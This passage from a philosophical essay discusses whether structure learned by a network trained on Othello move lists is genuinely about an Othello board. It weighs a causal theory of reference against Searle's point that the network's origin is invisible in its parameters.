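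The causal reply is convincing up to a point. Training on form can produce structure that mirrors part of the world, and that structure belongs to the network. But Searle could accept this and still ask what makes the structure *about* an Othello board, since it fits the half-turned board equally well, as it would any other system with the same pattern of relations. A causal theorist can answer that the lists of moves came from games of Othello, just as the word "hamburger" in a model's training text came from people who had eaten hamburgers. This answer depends on where the parameters came from. Someone working through the finished network by hand would not find that origin anywhere in the rule book, and a program with the same parameters but a different origin would run in exactly the same way.
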